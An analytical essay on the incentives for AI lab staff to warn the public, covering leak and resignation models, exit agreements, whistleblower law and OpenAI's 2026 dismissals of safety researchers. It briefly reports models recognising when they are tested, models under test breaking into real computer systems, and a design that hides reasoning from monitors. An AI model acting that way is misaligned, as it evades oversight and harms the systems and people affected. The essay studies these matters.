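What a leak contains also matters. Ebert, Schäfer and Schneider (2022), in *Information Leaks and Voluntary Disclosure*, compare leaks that reveal the whole result with leaks that reveal only that the firm has one. A full leak doesn't frighten a lab at the cut-off, because it gets the same trust as it would have by publishing. A leak that merely shows a result exists puts it in the same group as every lab with a worse score, at an average of y/2. If half of hidden results leak in this limited way, then

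y = 0.5 × y/2 + 0.5 × P,

and the lab withholds the worst 21%, with no penalty at all. Dye, in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, likewise found that firms withhold less when investors are more likely to learn whether the firm has information. An employee who tells the press only that a test took place may therefore do more to make the lab publish than one who leaks the score, and gives away fewer secrets.

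The result assumes that managers care about how the company looks in the short run. If they care only about the long run, they can wait for a leak before publishing, so the threat of one no longer deters them and the lab goes back to withholding the worst 30%. Patience therefore makes the lab less willing to publish, although in the basic model it makes a lab more willing to act on internal reports. Ebert and colleagues also find that as leaks become more frequent, disclosure can first fall and then rise. In their example, where firms have information 80% of the time and nine leaks in ten reveal everything, firms withhold the most when the chance of a leak is 72%.

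In the example above, a fixed penalty of 0.5 would end hiding. But Frenkel and colleagues show that no penalty can end hiding if the size of the penalty depends on how strongly outsiders suspect concealment, and if outsiders sometimes discover things the firm never knew. As hiding becomes rarer, outsiders suspect it less, so the penalty shrinks.

The effect of a penalty also depends on who receives it. In *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, Dye (2015) finds that in a wide range of cases, sellers disclose less when they owe buyers higher damages. Buyers who expect compensation will pay more for a silent firm, which makes silence more profitable. A fine paid to the state wouldn't have this effect. In *No news is good news*, Marinovic and Varas (2016) add that when firms can be sued for hiding bad news, they also publish less good news, because their silence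 already reassures investors.

### When a resignation is a credible warning

An employee who resigns in protest usually makes claims that outsiders can't check. But resigning can be expensive, and people rarely accept a large loss for something they don't believe. Economists call such an action a costly signal. It is informative if honest people are willing to accept the loss and dishonest people aren't.

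Let K be what an employee loses in pay, shares and career by resigning to warn the public. Let F be what the employee gains personally, such as fame or a job at a rival. An insincere employee will do it if F > K. A sincere one also cares about the chance of changing something, which the basic model valued at p × v. The resignation separates the two if

F < K < F + p × v.

With p × v = 5, as in the earlier example, and F = 3, outsiders can infer sincerity from a public resignation only if the sacrifice is between 3 and 8. Below 3, insincere employees also warn the public, so outsiders can't tell them from sincere ones. Above 8, even sincere employees stay. A lab whose shares have become extremely valuable may therefore have few public resignations, but any that occur deserve attention.

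Several things can make a resignation less informative. An employee whose shares have vested, and so belong to them outright, gives up much less by leaving. F rises when a rival hires critics or an audience rewards dramatic warnings, although a large audience may also raise p.

Outsiders can infer little from a single public resignation at a large lab, because even a sincere employee can be wrong. Suppose a lab has 3,000 staff and, even if its work were perfectly safe, one in 1,000 would become alarmed enough each year to quit in public. The chance of at least one such resignation in a year would be about 95%. If the work were dangerous and one in 100 quit this way, a resignation would be practically certain. The yearly total would distinguish the two cases much better, since outsiders would see about three resignations if the work were safe and about thirty if it were dangerous. For the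 same reason, outsiders can learn more from a letter signed by many employees than from one person's departure.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, a researcher who worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, announced his resignation from Anthropic in posts on X on 8 September 2026. He wrote of Anthropic and OpenAI that "neither company is acting responsibly". He argued that their safety work is inadequate given the pressure to compete, and that private companies shouldn't make decisions of this kind alone. He didn't call the safety work fake, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

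Coxon left Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested, according to Mills (2026), who interviewed him the next day for *Scoop*. Staff have to stay for six months before their shares vest, and he had been there for four. This is fairly good evidence that he was sincere, because someone who mainly wanted attention could have waited two months and had the shares as well. Mills contrasts him with researchers who resigned over safety after years in their jobs, presumably with their shares vested. Coxon also said he was leaving the industry, which would rule out a reward from a rival, although outsiders can confirm that only with time.

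The signal has weaknesses. We have only Coxon's own account of what he gave up, and Mills doesn't put a figure on it. He still owns shares in OpenAI, so he could gain from damage to Anthropic, but he accused both companies in the same posts, so this is an unlikely motive. He also became famous. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and *I Agree With Jacob*, by the blogger paddo (2026), put the figure at 169 million views by 13 September. That was 28 times the audience for the resignation post of Jan Leike, a safety researcher who left OpenAI in 2024. But Coxon's sincerity should be judged by the F he expected beforehand, and he could hardly have counted on such a response.

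Even if Coxon was sincere, outsiders learned little about events inside Anthropic. He told Mills that he hadn't seen the company compromise safety to keep ahead of competitors, but he feared that it would: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." The one daily experience of the work he described was that models recognise when someone is testing them. The rest of his warning was an informed person's forecast, with no documents or incident that a regulator could investigate.

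The more informative statement may have come from a colleague who stayed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems act as people intend), replied on X that Coxon was correct. He put the risk of human extinction from AI over the next ten years above 10%. He believed Anthropic was doing what it could, but conceded that it still had no plan for aligning AI far more capable than people and was not clearly on course to find one. The percentage is a personal estimate that nobody can check, but the admission about the plan is closer to a fact about the company, and few people are better placed to know it. An employer might also punish an employee for such an admission.

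Paddo recounts that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and published a plan under which the company would keep building. Paddo concludes that the dispute was never about the facts, which seems largely right. Coxon and Amodei both think the technology could be catastrophic, but they differ over whether a responsible person should keep developing it. Amodei's public agreement may encourage other employees to speak. But it also makes agreement less risky for the next employee, and therefore less informative than Hubinger's was.

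### Congress and the critics

Dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for urgent action within days, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). Representative Ted Lieu promoted a bipartisan bill to require a human-operated "kill switch" in AI systems. Senator Bernie Sanders announced legislation to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a select committee. The reaction was broader than the response to earlier warnings from lab staff and included legislators who seldom take part in these debates, according to BNN Bloomberg's *'AI could kill all humans'* (2026).

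It is hard to say how much of this Coxon caused. The summer's incidents, in which models under test broke into real computer systems, had already given legislators a reason to worry that didn't depend on anybody's opinion. Senator Ted Cruz mentioned a bill on catastrophic risks that he was writing with John Thune, the Senate majority leader, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. But Thune had said in July that he had been working on it for quite a while.

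The leaders who controlled the timetable did little at first. When Solender wrote on 11 September, the House had four working days left before the November elections, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned a vote on a narrow bill about data centres. Many Democrats talked about acting in 2027 if they won a majority. An employee deciding whether to follow Coxon's example could reasonably conclude that a resignation can reach almost everyone and still have a small p.

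Some legislators were unconvinced. A senior Democrat on a House committee, speaking anonymously, told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their credibility. This is roughly how a receiver in the cheap-talk model treats a sender who wants more alarm than the facts justify. It is a sensible response to an unsupported claim, but a legislator who responded this way to every extreme claim could never learn of an extreme danger from the people closest to it.

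Fortune reports that other critics suspect AI firms of talking about the threat to humanity to make their products seem all-powerful. Coxon denied that the warnings were a "marketing stunt", and the accusation fits him badly because he had given up his stake in Anthropic's success. It is more plausible against executives and staff who still own shares.

Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, made nearly the opposite complaint in October. In a letter to Amodei before Anthropic's expected share listing, he criticised the chief executive's "alarmist approach" and quoted Coxon and Hubinger (Stan, 2026, *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei*). He asked how the company could invite Americans to invest their savings while warning that its product might lead to their extinction.

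Outsiders should discount a lab's warnings as advertising if, as sceptics claim, the warnings help its share price. But Moreno thinks warnings drive investors away, which would mean that a lab gives up investment to be candid. The little evidence available suggests that the warnings drove few investors away from Anthropic, since according to Moreno's own letter, investors were discussing a valuation of about 42 times the company's revenue. Amodei therefore probably gave up little by agreeing with Coxon. Moreno wanted Amodei to talk more about how the technology could defend the country. Pressure of this kind gives labs more to lose by issuing frank warnings, so they would probably issue fewer, but the ones they did issue would be more believable.

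## How secrecy agreements and equity change the price of speaking

The basic model took r, the retaliation an employee expects for disclosing outside the lab, as given. Much of r comes from contracts that staff sign on joining or leaving. A lab can use these contracts to threaten former staff, whom it can no longer dismiss.

### What each term does to the choice

A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) forbids revealing specified confidential information. An employee who has signed one can't publish the results of a failed safety test, but can still call the company's published safety policy weak. A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism, even when it is based on public facts, so it rules out that remark too. Former staff bound by both can publicly share little of what the previous section called hard evidence, and can't voice critical opinions either.

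A clawback lets a company take back equity that has already vested. It ties the loss to speech, because a person who leaves quietly keeps the shares. Coxon, by contrast, forfeited his unvested shares by leaving Anthropic two months early, and would have lost them even if he had said nothing. A private company can achieve much the same effect as a clawback by refusing to let a former employee sell, since the shares are hard to turn into cash without its cooperation.

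Some agreements also forbid the signer to mention that the agreement exists, and this misleads outsiders. Suppose outsiders think there is a 50% chance that a lab has a serious hidden problem. If it has one, each of ten departing employees has a 20% chance of saying so, and if it doesn't, nobody complains. When all ten stay silent, outsiders should lower their estimate to about 10%. But if all ten have signed a secret gag, their silence is no evidence, and the right estimate is still 50%.

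### Why both sides may want the deal

Suppose that a departing employee's criticism would cost the lab 20, that speaking is worth 5 to the employee, and that the public would gain 100 from hearing it. Any payment between 5 and 20 in exchange for silence leaves both the lab and the employee better off. The public misses out on the gain of 100, but it has no part in the negotiation and doesn't know what the employee would have said.

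When silence harms third parties, economists call the harm a negative externality. *Nondisclosure agreements and externalities from silence*, by Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, identifies two such groups among ordinary employers and workers: job seekers, who can't find out which workplaces are bad, and better employers, who find it harder to stand out. A careful AI lab may also find it harder to stand out if a careless rival's staff can't describe how the rival works.

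A clawback is more a threat than a purchase of this kind. If the employee already owns shares worth 50, the lab can get a signature without paying anything by threatening to take them. Signing leaves the employee better off than refusing would, but worse off than if the lab had never asked.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign non-disparagement agreements since at least 2017, according to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong. The agreement barred signers from ever criticizing the company, made them liable for all damages OpenAI might suffer from a breach, and required them to keep its terms secret. A former employee from 2017, when OpenAI was purely a non-profit, commented that the threat to equity applied only to people who were there after 2019.

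The post estimated that over 500 people might have signed, including some who had since moved into government AI policy or safety testing. The figure was a rough count of former staff, and several people on the original list replied that they had never signed.

Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* recounts two cases, reviewed by Vox, in which the documents expired after seven days, leaving employees little time to find a lawyer. Most employees gave in. When one former employee declined and sought legal advice, OpenAI stopped saying it could cancel his equity and said instead that it could prevent him from selling it.

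Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had joined OpenAI in 2022, refused to sign its exit agreement when he resigned in 2024. TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* (2024) puts the equity he risked at about $2 million. In a LessWrong discussion started by simeon_c, Kokotajlo estimated that it was at least 85% of his family's net worth. He said he wanted to stay free to criticise OpenAI, although he wasn't yet sure what he would want to say. He was still bound by the confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he joined.

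Vox's Kelsey Piper first reported the agreement on 17 May 2024. A person who declined to sign it, or signed and then broke its terms, could lose all their vested equity, according to the passage that Willison (2024) reproduced that day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on X that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he was embarrassed by the provision and hadn't known about it.

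Piper then published company documents that made this harder to believe. Business Insider reported that they included incorporation papers from April 2023 for the holding company that managed OpenAI's equity. Altman had signed these papers, which by Piper's account gave the company almost arbitrary power over the shares. His signature doesn't prove that he read or remembered every clause, but he had at least formally approved the power behind the threat.

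On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not do so, whether or not they had signed the agreement. It also released them from the non-disparagement terms, except where the promise was mutual, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, apologised for the distress, and Kokotajlo kept his shares.

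The release was less complete than it sounded. One former employee commented on the LessWrong post that the original agreement allowed changes only in writing signed by both sides, so the legal status of an email was unclear. Another wanted to announce his release but realised he might still be bound not to admit that the agreement existed, so he wrote to the human resources department for permission and got it. At the time of the post, only five people had publicly said that OpenAI had released them.

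Perhaps surprisingly, the arrangement stayed secret for a long time. If each of 500 leavers had only a 0.5% chance of refusing and then talking, the chance that none of them would do so is about 8%. Most leavers must have stood to lose so much by refusing that their chance of doing so and then talking was even lower than 0.5%.

### The Right to Warn letter and the SEC complaint

On 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after the release, Kokotajlo and twelve others published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the thirteen signatories worked or had worked at OpenAI. The four who still worked there all signed anonymously, which suggests that they didn't think the apology had made it safe to speak. The letter asked AI companies to commit to four things:

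1. Not to make or enforce agreements that prohibit criticism over risks, and not to punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
2. To provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns about risk with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. To support open criticism, including in public, as long as trade secrets stay protected.
4. Not to retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

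The first request would lower r for criticism based on public facts. The second would lower r by hiding the speaker's identity, and might also raise p, the chance that speaking changes anything, by bringing the concern to people with authority. The fourth request would be the hardest for a lab to accept, because employees could disagree with it about whether the other processes had failed. But it is the closest to what the basic model requires, since it protects leaks mainly when the lab has failed to deal with a problem.

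In a letter dated 1 July, a lawyer for one or more anonymous whistleblowers asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to investigate OpenAI's contracts. The lawyer alleged that the agreements prohibited staff from reporting securities violations to the SEC and made them give up any right to a whistleblower award, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024). The SEC would not confirm or deny receiving a complaint, according to Business Insider's *Read the letter OpenAI whistleblowers sent to the SEC calling for action* (2024).

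Senator Charles Grassley, who had obtained the letter, wrote to Altman on 1 August to ask for the revised contracts (Grassley 2024). He also asked how many employees had requested OpenAI's permission to give information to federal authorities since 2023, and how often the company had agreed. Requiring such permission is a serious problem because employees then have to tell the company about a report before they can make it.

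### The least chance of success that justifies refusing

In the basic model an employee speaks if p × v > r, where v is what the change would be worth to them. For a person asked to sign a gag, r is the equity at stake, E, multiplied by the chance c that the company will really take it. Refusing is worthwhile if

p > c × E / v.

The first case assumes that Kokotajlo was certain to lose his $2 million. Here v is the largest sum that the employee thinks a charity should spend to bring about the same change. An employee who puts v at $20 million needs p to be more than 2/20, or 10%. The last column uses the $780,000 that Sarah Wynn-Williams accepted when she left Facebook, now Meta, according to Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*.

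| Value of success to the employee | $2 million, certain loss | $2 million, 25% chance of loss | $780,000, certain loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 million | 50% | 12.5% | 19.5% |
| $20 million | 10% | 2.5% | 3.9% |
| $100 million | 2% | 0.5% | 0.8% |

Kokotajlo didn't yet know what he wanted to say, so p was the chance that he would ever have something worth saying multiplied by the chance that saying it would do any good. If those chances were 50% and 10%, p was 5%, and he had to value success at more than $40 million to justify a guaranteed loss. The benefit of refusing to sign was also reduced by whatever he could have achieved after signing, for example by reporting to a regulator under legal protection.

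The middle column probably understates the force of an uncertain threat, because it assumes that every dollar lost hurts equally. The family's $2 million in shares was 85% of its wealth, so it had about $2.35 million in total and would have had about $350,000 left after losing them. If each halving of wealth hurts equally, a 25% risk of that loss is as bad as a certain loss of about $890,000, not $500,000, and at v = $20 million the required chance rises from 2.5% to 4.4%. A company can therefore deter people with a threat it may never carry out, particularly if most of their money is in its shares. This makes OpenAI's record of never taking back anyone's equity weak evidence that the clause was harmless.

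Kokotajlo's refusal to sign seems to have achieved most by exposing the contract. His later criticism was more general. In a New York Times interview quoted in Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, he accused OpenAI of "recklessly racing to be the first" to build AGI. He also told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that nearly half of the staff who had worked on long-term risks had left. A non-disparagement clause could have prevented both statements. Neither gave outsiders much to test, probably partly because he was still under his original NDA.

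### What labs have changed since

OpenAI removed the non-disparagement wording from its standard exit papers in May 2024, and some former staff have since spoken much more openly. Fortune (2025) reported that twelve of them filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company in April 2025, and that one, Todor Markov, accused Altman of having "directly lied to employees" about what he knew of company practices. Markov by then worked for Anthropic, a competitor, so outsiders have some reason to discount his view.

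Anthropic had also used non-disparagement terms. In the summer of 2024 Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, wrote on LessWrong that the company had included them by default in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States, but had never tied them to vested equity. He said it had begun removing them in June, that people who had signed them were free to say so, and that it would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns. This covers most of the letter's first request, but a promise not to enforce the terms, like the one in OpenAI's emails, is weaker than a contract without them.

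Google DeepMind has been slower. In November 2026, employees in London told the Washington Post that a non-disparagement clause, which many had signed as a condition of employment, kept them from telling the public about harms. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that dozens joined an internal discussion of the clause. One said that even if a court would never enforce it, its purpose was "to basically intimidate people". Google replied that it doesn't hold former employees to the clause and that recruits now get revised contracts, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). But the old contracts remain in dispute, and they cover the people who have been there longest and probably know the most.

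A company can also enforce such terms vigorously. In 2025, Wynn-Williams published a memoir critical of Facebook's executives. Meta, which disputes the book, persuaded an arbitrator to bar her from promoting it because she had signed a non-disparagement contract. The chilling effect goes well beyond the words of the contract. In *Meta Has Legally Gagged a Former Employee From Spilling Its Dark Secrets* (Wilkins, 2026), she describes rehearsing sentences before she speaks, in case one of them brings another legal letter. The dispute isn't about AI safety, but employees at Meta's AI lab can see what happened to her.

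Equity gives companies leverage over former staff even without a gag clause. In July 2026, a former OpenAI researcher named Ho, who had just started his own company, told Fortune (2026) he was worried about his vested but locked-up shares, which he called a "huge proportion" of his net worth. He didn't say this kept him from criticising OpenAI, but a person in his position has a financial reason not to harm the company, and no change to the exit papers would remove it. Public share listings would weaken that leverage once former staff could sell freely.

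### Legal limits on gag contracts

American law overrides some of these terms. SEC Rule 21F-17 prohibits companies from impeding anyone from reporting a possible securities violation to the agency. A dangerous model isn't a securities violation in itself, though misleading investors about one might be. The whistleblowers' lawyers also relied on the federal trade secrets law, according to Whistleblower Network News. That law grants immunity to a person who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected violation of law. The immunity doesn't cover an employee who takes the same document to a newspaper.

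Labour law partly limits secrecy agreements. In 2023 the National Labor Relations Board severely restricted non-disparagement terms in severance agreements, but its decision didn't cover supervisors (IT Brew, 2024). At a lab, that could exclude the team leaders who see the most. California, New Jersey and Illinois have passed laws against using NDAs to hide illegal conduct at work. All of these rules leave out employees who want to warn the public about something dangerous but legal.

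A secrecy clause can deter employees from speaking even if it is unenforceable. Bullock and Arnold (2025) argue in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that the threat of a lawsuit can discourage people who would eventually win it. They add that OpenAI's promise did not change the law, so any lab could still propose similar terms. They favour a provision in a pending federal whistleblower bill under which employees could not sign away their right to report.

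Britain may go further by letting victims of crime or workplace harassment speak to anyone they like despite an NDA, under changes the prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced in November 2026. Wynn-Williams urged him to apply the change to existing contracts and to protect AI insiders as well, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Whistleblower Wynn-Williams on UK NDA Ban* (2026). A new law that didn't cover existing contracts would do little for DeepMind's longest-serving staff.

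### What happened when states restricted NDAs

The best evidence on such limits comes from the three American states. Sockin, Sojourner and Starr used millions of reviews on Glassdoor, where workers rate their employers anonymously, to see what changed after the laws passed. The average rating fell by about 6% and mentions of harassment rose by 24%, according to the Upjohn Institute's summary of the results, *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026). Reviewers wrote about 8% more under "Cons" and no more under "Pros". They also became less likely to hide details of their identity, which makes a review more credible to job seekers.

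The drop in ratings was concentrated among firms that already had low ratings, and the gap between good and bad employers widened. If freer speech had mostly produced indiscriminate complaints, as a lab might fear, every firm's rating would have fallen by about the same amount. *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2022), an earlier version of the study, also found more work-related complaints to federal agencies, so the change wasn't confined to a review site.

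The laws followed the #MeToo movement, when workers may have become more willing to complain anyway. But the effect was strongest in industries that use NDAs heavily, which suggests the contracts were a cause.

Journalists also learned more when states weakened NDAs. Holstead, Huang and Pinto (2025), in *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News*, found that companies in those states received more press coverage, especially about legal issues and social responsibility. The articles were more negative and moved share prices more, which suggests that investors found new information in them. The increase was concentrated among companies that, like the leading AI labs, were large and already closely followed by the media.

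Some companies appear to have responded to state limits on NDAs by behaving better. An early draft of *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent* (deHaan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that workplace safety improved and companies filled vacancies faster after the limits were introduced. This fits the basic model, in which companies have less reason to suppress problems when exposure becomes more likely.

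These effects probably run in the same direction at AI labs, but their size may differ. A Glassdoor reviewer can describe a bullying manager without revealing technical information or risking much money. An engineer who describes a failed safety test may be disclosing confidential information, and may be one of only a few people who could have written the account.

### What confidentiality protects, and whether narrower terms would do

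NDAs protect secrets such as model weights, but they also make it easier for labs to share information with outsiders. One participant in the discussion of Kokotajlo's choice had signed OpenAI NDAs at least three times, once just to give a talk. He considered them reasonable because they covered only what he learned there. A former OpenAI employee who later worked at METR, which tests AI models, wrote that she wanted a reputation for keeping agreements so that labs would trust her with confidential information. If NDAs became worthless, labs might tell evaluators less.

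Non-disparagement clauses are harder to defend than NDAs. Employers can already sue for defamation, as the Financial Times' *The NDA boom is bad for both employers and workers* (2021) points out, and NDAs already protect trade secrets. A non-disparagement clause therefore mostly adds power over criticism that is true or honestly held. It can also help a company and a former employee end a dispute, and a mutual clause protects the employee too.

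A narrower contract could therefore drop the non-disparagement clause, at least for statements about risk, and list what the NDA covers: weights, training methods, customers' data and details that would help an attacker. It could also let signers reveal that the contract exists and give them enough time to consult a lawyer. In the earlier example, suppose 12 of the 20 a lab would lose from free speech comes from exposed secrets and 8 from embarrassment. The narrow contract prevents the loss of 12. The lab would still prefer to prevent the full loss of 20, so it may accept the narrow contract only under pressure from staff or the law.

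This would help less than the publicity about non-disparagement agreements might suggest. In the METR researcher's experience, the main obstacles to criticism were ordinary confidentiality agreements, labs' informal power to make life harder for critics and their colleagues, and researchers' own wish to seem neutral. She said fear of financial penalties had never affected her decisions.

Careful drafting also cannot always separate a secret from a warning. "The model helped a novice to design a pathogen, and we released it anyway" is confidential, but it is also what an overseer needs to know. An NDA can allow an employee to say this to a regulator but not to a newspaper. To inform the public, the METR researcher favoured a system in which a lab marks certain public statements, such as a promise to stop development at a given level of danger, and its employees can anonymously attach public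 caveats to them. Readers would then learn that somebody inside the lab disputed the promise, without necessarily learning any technical detail.

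## Leaks, leak investigations and disputed dismissals

Secrecy agreements mostly restrain former lab staff. Labs can fire current staff over a leak, and their colleagues then have to guess what the real offence was.

### From a stalled concern to a quieter lab

The cycle often starts when an employee reports a problem internally and nothing changes. Managers may have had good reasons to reject the report, but if they don't explain them, the employee may conclude that internal reporting doesn't work. Somebody then tells a journalist or an outside researcher. The lab looks for the source and restricts access to the documents and meetings that contained the information, so fewer people can spot the next problem. Those who do spot it have a new reason not to report it internally, because anyone who has complained about a problem is an obvious suspect if it leaks.

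Suppose 20 people can see a lab's safety tests. Each has a 10% chance per quarter of noticing a serious flaw, and reports 80% of what they notice. Management hears of the flaw with probability 1 − 0.92²⁰, or about 81%. If each person also has a 2% chance of leaking something, the chance of at least one leak is about 33%. After a leak, the lab restricts access to five people, and the investigation makes them so wary that they report only half of what they notice. Management's chance of hearing of the flaw falls to 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Even if frustration makes each of the five twice as likely to leak, the chance of at least one leak falls to about 18%.

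Managers can't count the warnings that nobody gave them, so if leaks fall after a crackdown, they would probably consider it a success. The cycle can therefore end in the mutual silence of the basic model, without an increase in leaks to alert managers that something is wrong.

### The case for controlling leaks

A lab that tolerated every leak would lose information too. Engineers write more frankly about a model's faults when they expect only colleagues to read their memos. If those memos keep appearing in newspapers, engineers will write fewer of them, and a later investigator will have fewer records to examine.

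Leaks can also damage the cause the leaker wants to help. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026, were trying to get AI companies to agree limits on model designs that are harder to monitor. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they say a press report on such designs undermined that work.

Labs also have to worry about theft and espionage. OpenAI fired three safety researchers weeks after one of its engineers was arrested for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). At the start of an inquiry, a company may not know whether it is looking for a worried researcher or a spy, and it may use the same methods for both.

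In the basic model, indiscriminate leaks weaken a lab's incentive to listen, so even a lab that honours every report has reason to stop such leaks. But the lab itself decides which leaks were unjustified.

### Why organisations tolerate some leaks

Governments have dealt with leaks for longer than AI labs have. In *The Leaky Leviathan* (2013), the law professor David Pozen asks why the American government had by then brought only about a dozen criminal cases against suspected leakers in the country's history, even though presidents regularly denounce leaks of classified information. The usual explanation is that leakers are hard to catch, but Pozen argues that officials also benefit from tolerating leaks. They anonymously give journalists information themselves, and readers find these planted stories more believable because other anonymous stories really are unauthorised. If the government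 eliminated real leaks, readers would know that the remaining anonymous stories were official.

In Pozen's account, leaks also compensate for excessive classification and for public distrust of a secretive executive branch. Agencies still discipline leakers, but mostly through informal penalties, such as shunning them or excluding them from meetings.

Lab executives also brief reporters, so they may share some of these interests. But labs will probably tolerate less leaking than the government does, because an American company can usually dismiss an employee quickly, while a prosecutor has to convince a jury.

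Selective tolerance is risky for staff. If written rules forbid nearly all outside contact and managers ignore most breaches, almost everyone will have broken one. A manager who wants to remove a critic can then find a real breach. The company's stated reason is true, but the critic would not have been fired without the criticism.

### What a dismissal should tell a colleague

Bayes' rule shows how to revise a probability when new evidence arrives. Suppose an employee thinks there is a 20% chance that their lab retaliates against critics. Any lab dismisses 2% of its critics each year for real breaches, and a retaliating lab dismisses another 10% for their criticism. The lab then dismisses a critic, and the employee's estimate becomes

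P(lab retaliates | dismissal) = (0.2 × 0.12) / (0.2 × 0.12 + 0.8 × 0.02) = 0.024 / 0.040 = 60%.

The chance that this particular dismissal was retaliation is a little lower, at (0.2 × 0.10) / 0.040 = 50%, because some critics at a retaliating lab do break its rules. An announcement by the lab that the critic broke its rules should not change either figure if a retaliating lab would have announced the same thing.

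The effect on reporting can be large. Suppose the employee would lose 100 if dismissed, in the units of the basic model, and speaking up adds 10 percentage points to the risk of dismissal if the lab retaliates. The expected retaliation, r, was then 0.2 × 0.10 × 100 = 2 beforehand. It is now 6, more than the benefit of 5 that the employee in the earlier example expected from speaking. A fair lab that dismissed somebody for a real breach deters this employee from speaking as much as a retaliating lab would, so it has a strong interest in showing that the breach was real.

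These figures depend on how often critics commit real breaches. A safety researcher who works with outside evaluators every day handles sensitive material and has many chances to break a rule. If labs dismiss 6% of people in such jobs for real breaches, the chance that the lab retaliates rises only to 40%, r rises to 4, and the employee still speaks.

Several dismissals at once can also mislead employees if they all came from one investigation, because they are then closer to a single piece of evidence. An employee who treated three such dismissals as independent events would become 98% sure that the lab retaliates, when 60% would be more accurate.

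### Why vague rules chill more than strict ones

Suppose a researcher can share up to 100 units of information with an outside evaluator and values each unit shared at 1. The researcher would again lose 100 if dismissed. Under a clear rule that permits 50 units, the researcher shares 50.

Now suppose the rule is vague, and the true limit is equally likely to be anywhere between 40 and 80. The average limit is 60, so the vague rule is more generous than the clear one. But each unit above 40 adds 1/40 to the chance of crossing the line. The expected loss from each unit is 100/40 = 2.5 and the benefit is only 1, so the researcher stops at 40.

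A vague policy thus makes a careful person follow the strictest plausible reading, even if the lab sincerely describes the policy as open. It does little to stop someone who has already decided to leak. A clear one helps only if it permits some outside contact, since a clear ban on all contact would reduce sharing to zero.

Labs can't foresee every case, particularly in an emergency, and precise rules may encourage people to go as far as the rules allow. A lab could deal with much of this by appointing someone to give quick written answers and promising not to punish anyone who relied on one.

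### OpenAI's dismissals in autumn 2026

Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni worked on safety at OpenAI. They had helped write a July 2025 paper on monitorability, which is how well people can detect a model's misbehaviour from its chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes out. Korbak was the technical contact for the evaluator METR in the Hugging Face investigation. Balesni was working on commitments across several companies to keep models monitorable. Wang helped lead work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

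On 1 September the news site The Information published an article about the technique behind Astra, a new OpenAI model, according to Forlini (2026) in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. The technique reportedly improves performance but makes the model's reasoning less visible to people. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak and began looking for its source, Free Press Journal reports.

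The Wall Street Journal broke the news of the dismissals on 1 October, reporting that the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an unnamed outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and had broken the trust essential to its work. The first version of the story did not name the researchers, and the newspaper later added their names from anonymous sources, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers, WSJ Reports* (2026).

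A week later the three published their letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two other internal oversight bodies. In it they respond to OpenAI's allegations and to rumours among the staff. The last column of the table below lists records that could be used to check each reply.

| Allegation or rumour | The researchers' reply | Records that could test it |
|---|---|---|
| They were the source for The Information's article | They were not, and don't know who was | Access logs; the reporters' own knowledge |
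| Korbak shared too much with METR | He tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still developing during the investigation | Dated drafts of the policies; his messages to METR |
| Balesni shared too much with outsiders | He discussed the work with board members and executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details | Messages to his managers; the documents he sent |
| Wang read an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked; she reported opening a sensitive message within minutes | IT requests; email timestamps |
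| They shared a board-level memo | OpenAI never raised this with them, and they believe it is a mistake | The investigation file |

The letter argues that Korbak and Balesni's contact with outsiders was part of their jobs and within OpenAI's norms at the time. It doesn't deny that they gave those outsiders information, so in their case the dispute is largely about what the company had permitted.

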